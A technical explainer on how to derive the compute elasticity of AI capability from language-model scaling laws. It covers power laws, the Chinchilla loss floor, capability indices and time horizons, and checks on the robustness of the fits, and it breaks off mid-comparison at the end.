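# Deriving the compute elasticity of AI capability from scaling-law exponents

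## What a compute elasticity of capability is

The compute elasticity of AI capability is the percentage by which a chosen measure of a model's capability rises when developers train the model with one percent more compute and change nothing else about the training. Economists use elasticities in the same way, for example to describe how demand responds to price. If the elasticity is 0.45, one percent more compute raises measured capability by about 0.45 percent.

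AI models improve through larger training runs and better methods, and a chart of progress over time shows only their combined effect. Multiplying the compute elasticity of capability by the growth in compute gives the growth in capability due to larger training runs. The rest must come from better algorithms and data.

The derivation usually starts from a scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to the results of many training runs to relate the size of a run to the model's error. The exponent in this equation is an elasticity of error, and most of the work is in converting it into an elasticity of capability.

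### Compute, loss and power laws

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI of 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, about 11,000 times as much. According to the paper, compute in notable frontier runs has grown by around 4.5 times a year since 2010. Quantities that grow by multiplication are easier to handle with the natural logarithm, ln, which turns multiplication into addition. Multiplying compute by ten adds ln 10 ≈ 2.30 to ln C, and doubling it adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

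Loss, written L, is a language model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its error on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats, and a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.0 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.0), or 13.5 percent, for the right token, and a loss of 1.9 nats corresponds to 15 percent.

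A power law is a relation of the form Y = a·C^b, where b is the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln Y = ln a + b·ln C, the school equation of a straight line, with b as its slope. So an exponent is a slope on log-log axes, that is, on a graph where both axes are logarithmic. Take an invented capability measure that follows Y = C^0.45, with compute counted in multiples of some small starting run:

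| Compute C | log₁₀ C | Capability Y | log₁₀ Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.82 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2 | 7.94 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 22.4 | 1.35 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies Y by about 2.8, whatever the starting level, and the last column rises by 0.45 for every increase of 1 in the second. The slope is the same for any logarithm base, as long as both axes use the same one.

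"0.45 percent per percent" holds only for changes of a few percent. For larger changes, Y is multiplied by the compute factor raised to the power 0.45. Doubling compute raises Y by 37 percent (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37), and ten times the compute raises it by 182 percent (10^0.45 ≈ 2.82). Multiplying the percentage rise in compute by 0.45 would incorrectly give 45 and 405 percent.

### Elasticity and semi-elasticity

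In symbols the compute elasticity is

ε = d ln Y / d ln C = (dY/dC) · (C/Y),

where d stands for a very small change. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define elasticity this way and describe it as the local slope on logarithmic axes, which for a power function is the same everywhere and equal to the exponent.

Most capability measures do not follow a power law, so their elasticity is local and varies with the amount of compute. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute takes a model from 40 to 60 percent on a test, and a later tenfold increase takes it from 80 to 90 percent. The average elasticity is ln(60/40) / ln 10 ≈ 0.18 over the first increase and ln(90/80) / ln 10 ≈ 0.05 over the second. Both are correct, so an elasticity for such a measure needs to be stated with the range of compute it covers.

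Percentage changes also make no sense on a scale whose zero is arbitrary. The right quantity for such a scale is the semi-elasticity, k = dY / d ln C, which is the number of points gained per unit increase in ln C, or each time compute is multiplied by about 2.72. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fit a straight line, index = k·ln C + b, to models from Meta's LLaMA series and get an average k of 0.168. At that rate, multiplying compute by ten adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 points to the index.

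Converting the semi-elasticity of 0.168 into an elasticity gives a number that depends on where the scale's zero is, and that zero is simply the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande. GPT-4 scores 1.60, so the elasticity at that level would be 0.168/1.60 ≈ 0.105. If the zero were one point lower, GPT-4 would score 2.60 and the elasticity would be 0.065, though no model had changed and the semi-elasticity would still be 0.168. Multiplying the scale by a constant would change the semi-elasticity but not the elasticity, which is why a task length has the same elasticity in minutes as in hours.

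It matters that the definition holds the training recipe fixed. Epoch AI describes a better recipe as shifting the whole line relating capability to compute, so that a model reaches the same capability with less compute. Fitting a single line through models from different years mixes that shift into the slope. Ho and colleagues avoid this by measuring k only within a model family, meaning models of different sizes that share their algorithms and data.

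*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects the length of task that AI can complete by dividing past growth in that length by past growth in compute, then multiplying by expected future growth in compute. With task length doubling every seven months and compute growing by a factor of 4.5 a year, the ratio of past growth rates is 1.19/1.50 ≈ 0.79. This ratio looks like a compute elasticity but isn't one, because its numerator also includes growth that came from better methods. It may still be a good forecasting tool if methods keep improving in step with compute.

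### The chain rule

Scaling laws run from compute to loss, and people care about capability, so the derivation needs a link between the two. The chain rule of calculus supplies it:

(elasticity of Y to compute) = (elasticity of Y to loss) × (elasticity of loss to compute).

If one percent more compute lowers loss by 0.05 percent, and each percent off the loss raises Y by 9 percent, then one percent more compute raises Y by 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 percent. Both elasticities are negative, because more compute lowers loss and more loss lowers capability, so their product is positive. For power laws the rule also holds over large steps. Ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.891, which multiplies Y by 0.891^(−9) ≈ 2.8, as in the table above. If an index replaces Y, the first factor is the change in index points per proportional change in loss, and the product is k. Cunningham and colleagues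 use the same rule for longer chains, multiplying the elasticities of every step from one variable to the next.

Both factors must use the same middle quantity. Scaling laws divide loss into an irreducible part, which no amount of scale removes, and a reducible part. If the loss is 2.0 nats and 1.7 of them are irreducible, a fall of 0.01 nats is 0.5 percent of the total loss but 3.3 percent of the reducible loss. Either loss can be the middle quantity, but using total loss in one factor and reducible loss in the other makes the answer wrong by a factor of almost seven in this example.

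The rule also assumes that compute affects the score only through the loss, so two models with equal loss would get equal scores. This is an empirical assumption that needs checking.

### What one unit of each measure means

Benchmark accuracy is the share of a test's questions that a model answers correctly, measured in percentage points. Its maximum is 100, and its floor is often above zero. For example, random guessing scores about 25 on a multiple-choice test with four options per question.

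The log-odds of an accuracy p are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). This scale stretches out differences in accuracy near 0 and 100 percent. Each additional unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.72, so successive units take a model from 50 percent accuracy to 73, then 88, then 95.

A capability index is a single number per model, which statisticians infer from its scores on many benchmarks. Any one benchmark is soon too easy to separate the best models, and an index stitches together easy tests and hard ones whose results overlap. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve,

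score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(I − D))),

where I is the model's index, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, and they look for the values that fit all the scores best. A model whose index equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. One point on the index adds α to the log-odds, so its worth varies from benchmark to benchmark.

The version in public use is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI sets its scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. To show how ECI points translate into benchmark scores, Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. Going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, which has a gentle slope, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one.

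The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. The research non-profit METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people are timed on the tasks, and METR then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve of its success against task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of the tasks in minutes of skilled human work, and the model may take far less time to do them. The tasks are mostly software, and METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on its current set. In METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,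 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe model capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### How the choice of scale changes the number

If Y = C^0.45, then Y² = C^0.90. Squaring a measure doubles its elasticity but doesn't change how it ranks models.

Real measures differ in just this way. Ho and colleagues find that the time horizon is close to an exponential function of their index: horizon = e^(3.69·I − 4.58), with the index accounting for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Taking logarithms, a semi-elasticity of k on the index becomes an elasticity of 3.69k on the horizon. For the LLaMA 3.1 family, where k is 0.12, one line through the same models reads as follows:

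| Measure | Figure for compute | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Index I | k = 0.12 | adds 0.28 points |
| e^I | ε = 0.12 | multiplies by 1.3 |
| Time horizon | ε = 0.44 | multiplies by 2.8 |
| Time horizon squared | ε = 0.89 | multiplies by 7.7 |

The 0.44 is more an illustration than an estimate, because it depends on the family whose slope Ho and colleagues trust least, and their other two families have steeper slopes.

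Cunningham and colleagues give an elasticity of about 6.5. They define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI, so ten times the compute makes a model about three million times as "capable", which is a gain of 15 ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so 15 points would make the horizon about eight times as long, an elasticity of about 0.9. This is about twice the 0.44 for LLaMA 3.1, a real disagreement about the effect of compute. The rest of the gap between 6.5 and 0.44 comes from measuring capability differently, so an elasticity can't be interpreted without knowing its measure.

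There is a strong case that capability has no single right scale. The equation behind a capability index fits equally well if one adds the same constant to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty, or stretches all the gaps by a common factor, so the zero and the unit are conventions. The relative spacing of the scores is nearly as arbitrary. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, with a step from 100 to 110 in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but those steps are equal only because every benchmark is assumed to follow a logistic curve of the same shape. A different S-shaped curve could leave the models in nearly the same order but change the distances between them.

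The time horizon has a true zero and a unit that anyone understands, but treating minutes as capability gives implausible results. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, o3's about 110 and GPT-5's about 137, so the step from o3 to GPT-5 would be nearly seven times the step from zero to GPT-4. Comparing ratios is more sensible, but equal ratios can still represent unequal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

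Several uses of the elasticity do not need a natural unit of capability. Ho and colleagues make this point about estimating algorithmic progress, where the unit cancels because one divides a gain in index points by k. Cunningham and colleagues provide another example in asking whether AI that helps with AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, this depends on the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency, which they take to be the same 6.5, multiplied by the elasticity of research effort to capability. With their remaining term at 1, the product passes 1 if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by more than about 15 percent (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). If capability is instead measured as e^(ECI/10), the first elasticity drops to 0.65 and the threshold for the second rises to 1.5, but the required productivity gain per ECI point is still about 15 percent.

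That answers the objection for any calculation that uses capability only to link two other quantities. But to know whether the next tenfold increase in compute will matter as much as the last one did, we would need a scale on which equal steps are equally important, and no measure available so far is guaranteed to have that property.

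## Derive the elasticity of loss from a scaling-law fit

Researchers have described how loss depends on compute with two forms of scaling law. In the older form, loss is a pure power of compute, and its elasticity is the exponent. The newer form adds a floor, called the irreducible loss. Deriving the elasticity from this form takes more algebra, and for large training runs the result is several times smaller.

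### The pure power law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. When a run makes the best use of its compute, they found, loss follows

L = (C₀/C)^0.050,

where C₀ is about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. The elasticity of loss is therefore −0.050 at every scale. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20 times the compute, which is about a million. The paper also has an exponent of 0.057, for runs that all process the same amount of text between updates of the parameters, but Kaplan and colleagues recommend 0.050 for making predictions.

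A pure power law predicts that loss approaches zero as compute grows, but loss can't, because even a perfect model could not be certain whether "tea" or "coffee" comes after "she ordered a cup of". Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trend had to level off, and they estimated where. At about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP and 1.7 nats, their law for compute starts to predict a lower loss than their law for data allows. They warned that these values were highly uncertain, by as much as a factor of ten either way. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 24 times as much compute as their central figure, so by their own estimate the pure power law is a poor guide to frontier models.

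### The law with a floor

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted a power law plus a constant to the loss of models trained on images, video and mathematics problems. The constant, or irreducible loss, estimates the entropy of the data, which is how unpredictable the next token is even to an ideal predictor. The power-law term, or reducible loss, estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the same decomposition as an exact identity, in which expected loss equals the entropy plus the average divergence. For language, Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of the irreducible loss even with results from GPT-3, and they kept a power law without a constant.

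Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did estimate one. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training. Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The equation is known as the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model they built to test their conclusions.

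The published numbers turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the paper's plots, and the published equation did not fit them well. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had made things worse. Their corrected version is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

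For the Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this gives 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.974 nats. The irreducible term, 1.817, is about 92 percent of that loss.

The numbers in both laws are dated because they come from small models and old training recipes, but the form of the Chinchilla law is still widely used. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the base for a growing family of laws that add terms for repeated data, numerical precision, data quality and many other factors.

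### From two exponents to one

The Chinchilla law has two inputs, N and D, and a compute elasticity needs one. The link between them is the approximation

C = 6ND.

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

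With a fixed compute budget, a bigger model leaves room for fewer tokens, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the law gives

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the middle term falls and the last one rises. Loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, that is, where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0.

Multiplying through by N and writing the last term in terms of D again turns this into

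α·(A/N^α) = β·(B/D^β).

At the best split, one percent more parameters would lower the loss as much as one percent more tokens. The Chinchilla model nearly meets this condition under the corrected fit, where the two sides are 0.348 × 0.081 ≈ 0.028 for parameters and 0.366 × 0.075 ≈ 0.027 for tokens.

Solving for N and D gives the optimal split as a function of compute:

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

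The last step is to put these back into the law. Raising N to the power −α gives compute the exponent −αβ/(α+β), and raising D to the power −β gives it the same exponent. Both terms therefore shrink in step and add up to a single power law:

L = E + K·C^(−q), with q = αβ/(α+β),

where K collects the constants. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give the same expression for the exponent.

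q is easier to remember as 1/q = 1/α + 1/β. Cutting the parameter term by one percent takes about 1/α percent more parameters, and cutting the data term by one percent takes about 1/β percent more tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the percentages add. With the corrected exponents, cutting reducible loss by one percent takes about 2.9 + 2.7 = 5.6 percent more compute.

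The published exponents give q = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154, and the corrected ones give (0.348 × 0.366)/(0.348 + 0.366) ≈ 0.178. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/q) times the compute, so this small difference in q lowers the required multiple from about 91 to about 49.

The derivation assumes that developers keep the optimal split between parameters and tokens as they scale up. The split doesn't matter for the first percent of extra compute, because at the optimum, spending it on either one lowers the loss equally. It does matter for larger increases. If α and β are both 1/3, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 32 percent when the split stays optimal, but by 27 percent when all the extra compute goes into more tokens.

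A run that splits its compute poorly between parameters and training tokens also has a higher loss than a well-split run with the same compute. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Under the corrected fit, its loss is 2.00 nats, which a well-split run would reach with about half the compute. That reduction in compute comes from a better split, so it should not count towards the compute elasticity.

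### The elasticity of total loss

The reducible loss, L − E = K·C^(−q), is a pure power law, so its elasticity is −q at every scale. For the total loss, differentiating L = E + K·C^(−q) gives dL/dC = −qK·C^(−q−1). Multiplying by C/L, as the definition of an elasticity requires, and writing L − E for K·C^(−q) gives

elasticity of total loss = −q·(L − E)/L.

The fraction (L − E)/L is the reducible share of the loss. As compute grows, this share shrinks, and so does the elasticity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the loss minus the floor E plots as a straight line on log-log axes. The total loss bends and flattens on the same axes.

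A recent refit makes the arithmetic easy. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, went back to the data that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed. They set α and β to 1/3 on theoretical grounds, which makes q equal to 1/6, and fitted the remaining constants to the compute-optimal points:

L = 1.76 + 1,710·C^(−1/6).

Whether the exponent really is the same for all such models is a separate question, but the fit to these points is very close. At 10^24 FLOP, C^(−1/6) is 10^(−4), so the reducible loss is 0.171 nats and the total is 1.931. The reducible share is 0.171/1.931 ≈ 0.089, and the elasticity is −0.089/6 ≈ −0.015. The same calculation at three scales gives:

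| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Reducible share | Elasticity of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.541 | 2.301 | 23.5% | −0.039 |
| 10^24 | 0.171 | 1.931 | 8.9% | −0.015 |
| 10^26 | 0.079 | 1.839 | 4.3% | −0.007 |

The elasticity equals Kaplan's −0.050 where the reducible share is 0.050 × 6 = 0.30. The total loss is then 1.76/0.70 ≈ 2.51 nats, which corresponds to about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. This is roughly enough compute to train the largest of the Kaplan models on 15 billion tokens, and less than a tenth of GPT-2's estimated training compute. Beyond that point, the pure power law overstates the effect of compute on loss, by a factor of about 3.4 at 10^24 FLOP and 7 at 10^26.

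The bottom two rows of the table are extrapolations. The runs used for the fit ranged from about 2.5 × 10^18 to 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP, so 10^26 is about 18,000 times the largest. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla form by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting the losses of larger ones. The predictions got worse as the compute gap between the two grew.

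Other fits give similar elasticities. In the order of the table's rows, the corrected 2024 fit gives −0.038, −0.013 and −0.006, and the original 2022 constants give −0.042, −0.018 and −0.009. Liu and Gore also fitted a separate collection of training runs called Farseer, and their equation (L = 1.52 + 1,590·C^(−1/6)) gives −0.041, −0.016 and −0.008. At 10^26, the largest elasticity is about 50 percent larger in magnitude than the smallest. Their agreement is only limited support for these values, because every fit assumes that loss is a constant floor plus a single power-law term in compute.

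For a large change in compute, calculating the loss at both ends is safer than extrapolating a local elasticity. Applying the −0.039 from the first row to a thousandfold increase would take the loss from 2.301 to 1.755 nats, slightly below the floor. The equation gives 1.931 nats, an average elasticity of −0.025 over that increase.

### Mistaking q for the elasticity of total loss

The most common error is to use a paper's value of q, say 0.154 or 0.178, as the elasticity of total loss. This overstates the elasticity by a factor of L/(L − E), the inverse of the reducible share of loss. With the 2026 refit, that factor is about 4 at 10^21 FLOP, 11 at 10^24 and 23 at 10^26, so the error is larger for the high-compute models that people most want to forecast.

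A run at 10^24 FLOP with a loss of 1.931 nats has a reducible loss of 0.171 nats above the floor of E = 1.76. With q = 1/6, using ten times the compute multiplies only the reducible part by 10^(−1/6) ≈ 0.68, which lowers it to 0.117. The total falls to 1.877, a drop of 2.8 percent. Applying q to the total loss by mistake gives 1.32 nats, which is impossible under the fitted law because it is far below the floor. Comparing a predicted loss with E is a quick way to catch this error, though over small steps the wrong answer can still be above the floor.

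The same confusion affects comparisons between papers. Kaplan's 0.050 and Chinchilla's 0.154 look like a threefold disagreement about the returns to compute, but 0.050 describes total loss and 0.154 describes reducible loss. Pearce and Song trace the gap to the lack of a floor in Kaplan's fit, the small size of Kaplan's models and a different way of counting parameters. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it fits the same runs with and without a floor. The exponent is 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with a fitted floor of about 0.99 nats. At a loss of 3 nats, the reducible share under the second fit is 0.67, so the elasticity of total loss is 0.67 × 0.065 ≈ 0.044, which matches the first fit.

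### Which quantity to carry forward

Total loss and reducible loss are two candidates for the middle quantity in the chain rule, and perplexity is another. Perplexity is e^L, and one can think of it as the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is in effect choosing. Its logarithm is simply L, so its elasticity is the change in loss, in nats, per unit increase in ln C. This equals −q·(L − E). With the 2026 refit, the three compare as follows at 10^24 FLOP:

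| Quantity | Elasticity formula | Elasticity at 10^24 FLOP | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss, L − E | −q | −0.167 | falls 32% |
| Total loss, L | −q·(L − E)/L | −0.015 | falls 2.8% |
| Perplexity, e^L | −q·(L − E) | −0.029 | falls 5.3% |

Every row describes the same improvement of about 0.05 nats. Which one to use depends on how the link from loss to score is written. The elasticity of total loss applies if capability is a power of total loss. If capability is instead a power of the loss above the floor E, the right elasticity is −q, and E must have the same value as in the scaling law. For an S-shaped curve that takes loss in nats as its input, the right quantity is the change in nats per unit of ln C, which is the perplexity row.

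In the invented link from the earlier chain-rule example, each 1 percent cut in total loss raised capability Y by 9 percent. With Kaplan's exponent, this gave a compute elasticity of 9 × 0.050 = 0.45. At 10^24 FLOP, the law with a floor gives 9 × 0.0148 ≈ 0.13. Using q instead would wrongly give 9 × 0.167 = 1.5, because q applies to reducible loss and the factor of 9 applies to total loss. To use reducible loss, the link has to change too. A 1 percent cut in reducible loss cuts total loss by only 0.089 percent, which raises Y by 0.80 percent, so the elasticity is again 0.80 × 0.167 ≈ 0.13.

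The choice makes no difference at a single point if it is applied consistently. It matters when someone fits a link at one scale and uses it at another, because the choice determines which relation is held constant between the two scales.

A thought experiment by Kaplan and colleagues provides a good argument for using reducible loss. If a random string of tokens were added to every text, the loss would rise by a constant without the model becoming any worse at language. The elasticity of total loss would fall, but that of reducible loss would not change. They suggested that distance from the noise floor would then be the more meaningful measure, and that even small reductions in it might represent large gains in quality.

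Henighan and colleagues found some evidence for this when they took image-generating models of different sizes and trained them further to classify pictures. The classification loss kept falling as a power law in model size, even where the generative loss had nearly reached its floor. This result concerns images and model size, so it applies to language and compute only by analogy. Still, it is a reason not to conclude from the total-loss elasticity of −0.007 at 10^26 FLOP that more compute has stopped being useful. If compute grows from there by a factor of 4.5, about a year's growth at the historical rate, total loss falls by only 1 percent but reducible loss falls by 22 percent.

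Reducible loss depends on the loss floor, E, which nobody has observed. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted two laws to the same grid of training runs at Meta. The Chinchilla form put the floor at 1.75 nats. Their own form, which raises the sum of the parameter and data terms to a fitted power, put it at 1.14 and predicted larger runs more accurately. The fits imply compute exponents of about 0.16 and 0.10, respectively. Yet at a total loss of 2.7 nats, which both laws reach at around 10^20 FLOP, the elasticities of total loss are −0.057 and −0.061. As Videau and colleagues explain, their data determine the total loss but not how it divides between the floor and the reducible part.

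So within the range of compute that the training runs cover, total loss, or equivalently its change in nats, is the safer quantity to use in later steps. Outside that range, the result depends on the irreducible loss E, because E determines how fast the elasticity of total loss shrinks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lists the choice of irreducible loss among the main sources of uncertainty in its extrapolations. Anyone extrapolating to frontier scale should repeat the calculation with more than one plausible value of E, refitting q and K each time because their fitted values depend on E.

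Perplexity is convenient when a link takes loss in nats, but it is awkward for comparing models with different tokenizers. If one model's tokens are twice as long as another's, its total loss and its floor per token are both roughly twice as large. The elasticities of total and reducible loss stay the same because the factor of two cancels. But the elasticity of perplexity doubles, from −0.029 to −0.057 at 10^24 FLOP, even though the model with longer tokens predicts the text no better.

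## Check how firmly the data fix the loss exponent

The elasticity of total loss, −q·(L − E)/L, is only as reliable as the fitted values of q and E. Published estimates of both have varied with how researchers counted parameters, how they searched for the best fit and which equation they chose. It makes sense to check the parameter counts first, because no later step can correct an error in them.

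### What the fit counted

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the power at about 0.5. This power is called the allocation exponent, and in the Chinchilla law it equals β/(α+β). Much of the gap arose because Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, out of their parameter counts.

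Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count changes the slope because they make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones. In the architectures that Hoffmann and colleagues used, embeddings account for about 16 million of the smallest model's 42 million parameters, or about 40 percent, and about 1 percent of the largest model's 15 billion. Excluding them therefore lowers the small models' counts by the largest proportion. This stretches the small end of a log-log graph, so the same fall in loss covers a longer distance and the slope looks flatter. Kaplan's smallest model had only 768 counted parameters but still needed an embedding for every token in its vocabulary, so the omitted parameters far outnumbered the counted ones.

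Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, measured how much such errors matter by adding a constant to every parameter count in the Chinchilla data and refitting the law. As the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million, the size exponent α rose from 0.199 to 0.481. With β at its corrected value of 0.366, that would move q from 0.13 to 0.21. For example, if the true size is 40 million and the count is 80 million, a 1 percent larger model raises the count by only 0.5 percent, so the fitted exponent must be larger to produce the same fall in loss. The largest constants, positive or negative, are nearly as big as the smallest model, so these are extreme cases. An error that multiplies every count by the same factor leaves α almost unchanged.

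Real corrections have had effects of similar size. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Pearce and Song found that including embedding parameters raised α from 0.135 to 0.366. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) found that including the output layer, which produces the probability of each possible next token, raised α from 0.072 to 0.152.

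Compute counts can contain the same mistake, because leaving out the output layer's arithmetic understates the compute of small runs most. Porian and colleagues traced the rest of the gap to tuning and to the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs to its full value. A fixed-length warm-up can take up much of a short run and leave it with a higher loss than necessary. A scaling law fitted to such runs attributes to compute an improvement that came from better settings.

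It is less clear how much the schedules mattered. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced most of the gap with two-layer transformers without changing the schedule. The best model size and the best number of tokens grew at nearly the same rate when they counted embeddings, but the allocation exponent was 0.74, close to Kaplan's, when they left embeddings out. They suggest that schedules may matter more for deeper models.

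One can check a new fit by counting every parameter and operation, including those in the output layer, and then refitting without the smallest models. If q changes noticeably, the small models are probably distorting it.

### How wide the confidence interval is

Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty of a fit with a bootstrap. They draw many random samples from their training runs, with repeats allowed, refit the law to each sample and see how much the estimates vary. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval only about 0.001 wide for the allocation exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues argued that this was implausibly narrow, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged the point.

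Sun and Xiao (2026) removed the remaining objection that Besiroglu and colleagues' reconstructed data might contain errors. In *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, they decoded 115 training runs from the vector figure in the published file, which stores the exact coordinates of each marker as drawing instructions. Their estimate of the exponent was about 0.50, as before, but the interval was about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the reported width.

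They also found that the narrow interval reappears if each bootstrap refit starts from the original fit's estimates. Besiroglu and colleagues had blamed the narrow interval on an optimizer that stopped too early. The two explanations are compatible, since in both cases the refits barely move from where they began. Any paper with a surprisingly small error bar is worth checking for this problem.

This interval is for the allocation exponent, but the compute elasticity depends on q. The allocation exponent depends only on the ratio of α to β, so it is 0.5 whether both are 0.30 or both are 0.40, while q rises from 0.15 to 0.20. A paper can therefore estimate precisely how to divide compute between parameters and tokens while leaving the returns to compute uncertain. The remedy is to calculate the elasticity at the scale of interest from every bootstrap refit and take the interval from those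 values.

### How the fitting method affects the answer

A bootstrap repeats the same fitting method on each sample, so it can't reveal a fault in the method. In one popular method, which uses isoFLOP curves, researchers train models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets and plot loss against the logarithm of model size. They fit a parabola to each budget's points and take the model size at its lowest point as the best for that budget.

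The true curve is lopsided unless α and β are equal, so the parabola's lowest point is slightly off. Czech and colleagues show that if the sampled sizes are centred on the true optimum, the estimate is off by the same factor at every budget. This error changes only the constant in front, not the allocation exponent. With the published Chinchilla exponents, the constant is off by 0.3 percent when the sampled sizes run from half to twice the optimum, and by 4.1 percent when they run from a sixteenth to sixteen times it.

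The loss exponent q is unaffected for the same reason. The lowest loss on each parabola is wrong by a fixed fraction of the reducible loss, which changes K in L = E + K·C^(−q) but not q. But if the sampled sizes drift away from the optimum as compute grows, that fraction varies with compute and the fitted q is wrong too.

Real experiments are sometimes poorly centred. When Czech and colleagues applied the parabola method to the published runs for Meta's Llama 3, its estimate of the optimal number of training tokens was about 60 percent higher than that from a direct fit of the whole law. If the direct fit is right, using the parabola method's estimate at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model would waste 6.5 percent of the compute. They eliminated nearly all of this waste by removing budgets with off-centre sampling or too little curvature.

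They recommend fitting E, A, B, α and β directly. For any given α and β, ordinary linear regression finds the best values of the other three, so the search only has to cover the two exponents. Searching a dense grid of them avoids getting stuck at a poor local optimum. This method requires minimising squared errors in the loss itself, whereas most published fits use errors in the logarithm of the loss.

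A good search still leaves the problem that E and the exponents can trade off. A high floor with a fast-shrinking reducible loss can look almost the same as a lower floor with a slow-shrinking one, as long as the data cover only a limited range. Take the curve L = 1.76 + 1,710·C^(−1/6), and compare it with one that has a floor of 1.60, an exponent of 0.138 and the same loss at 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP:

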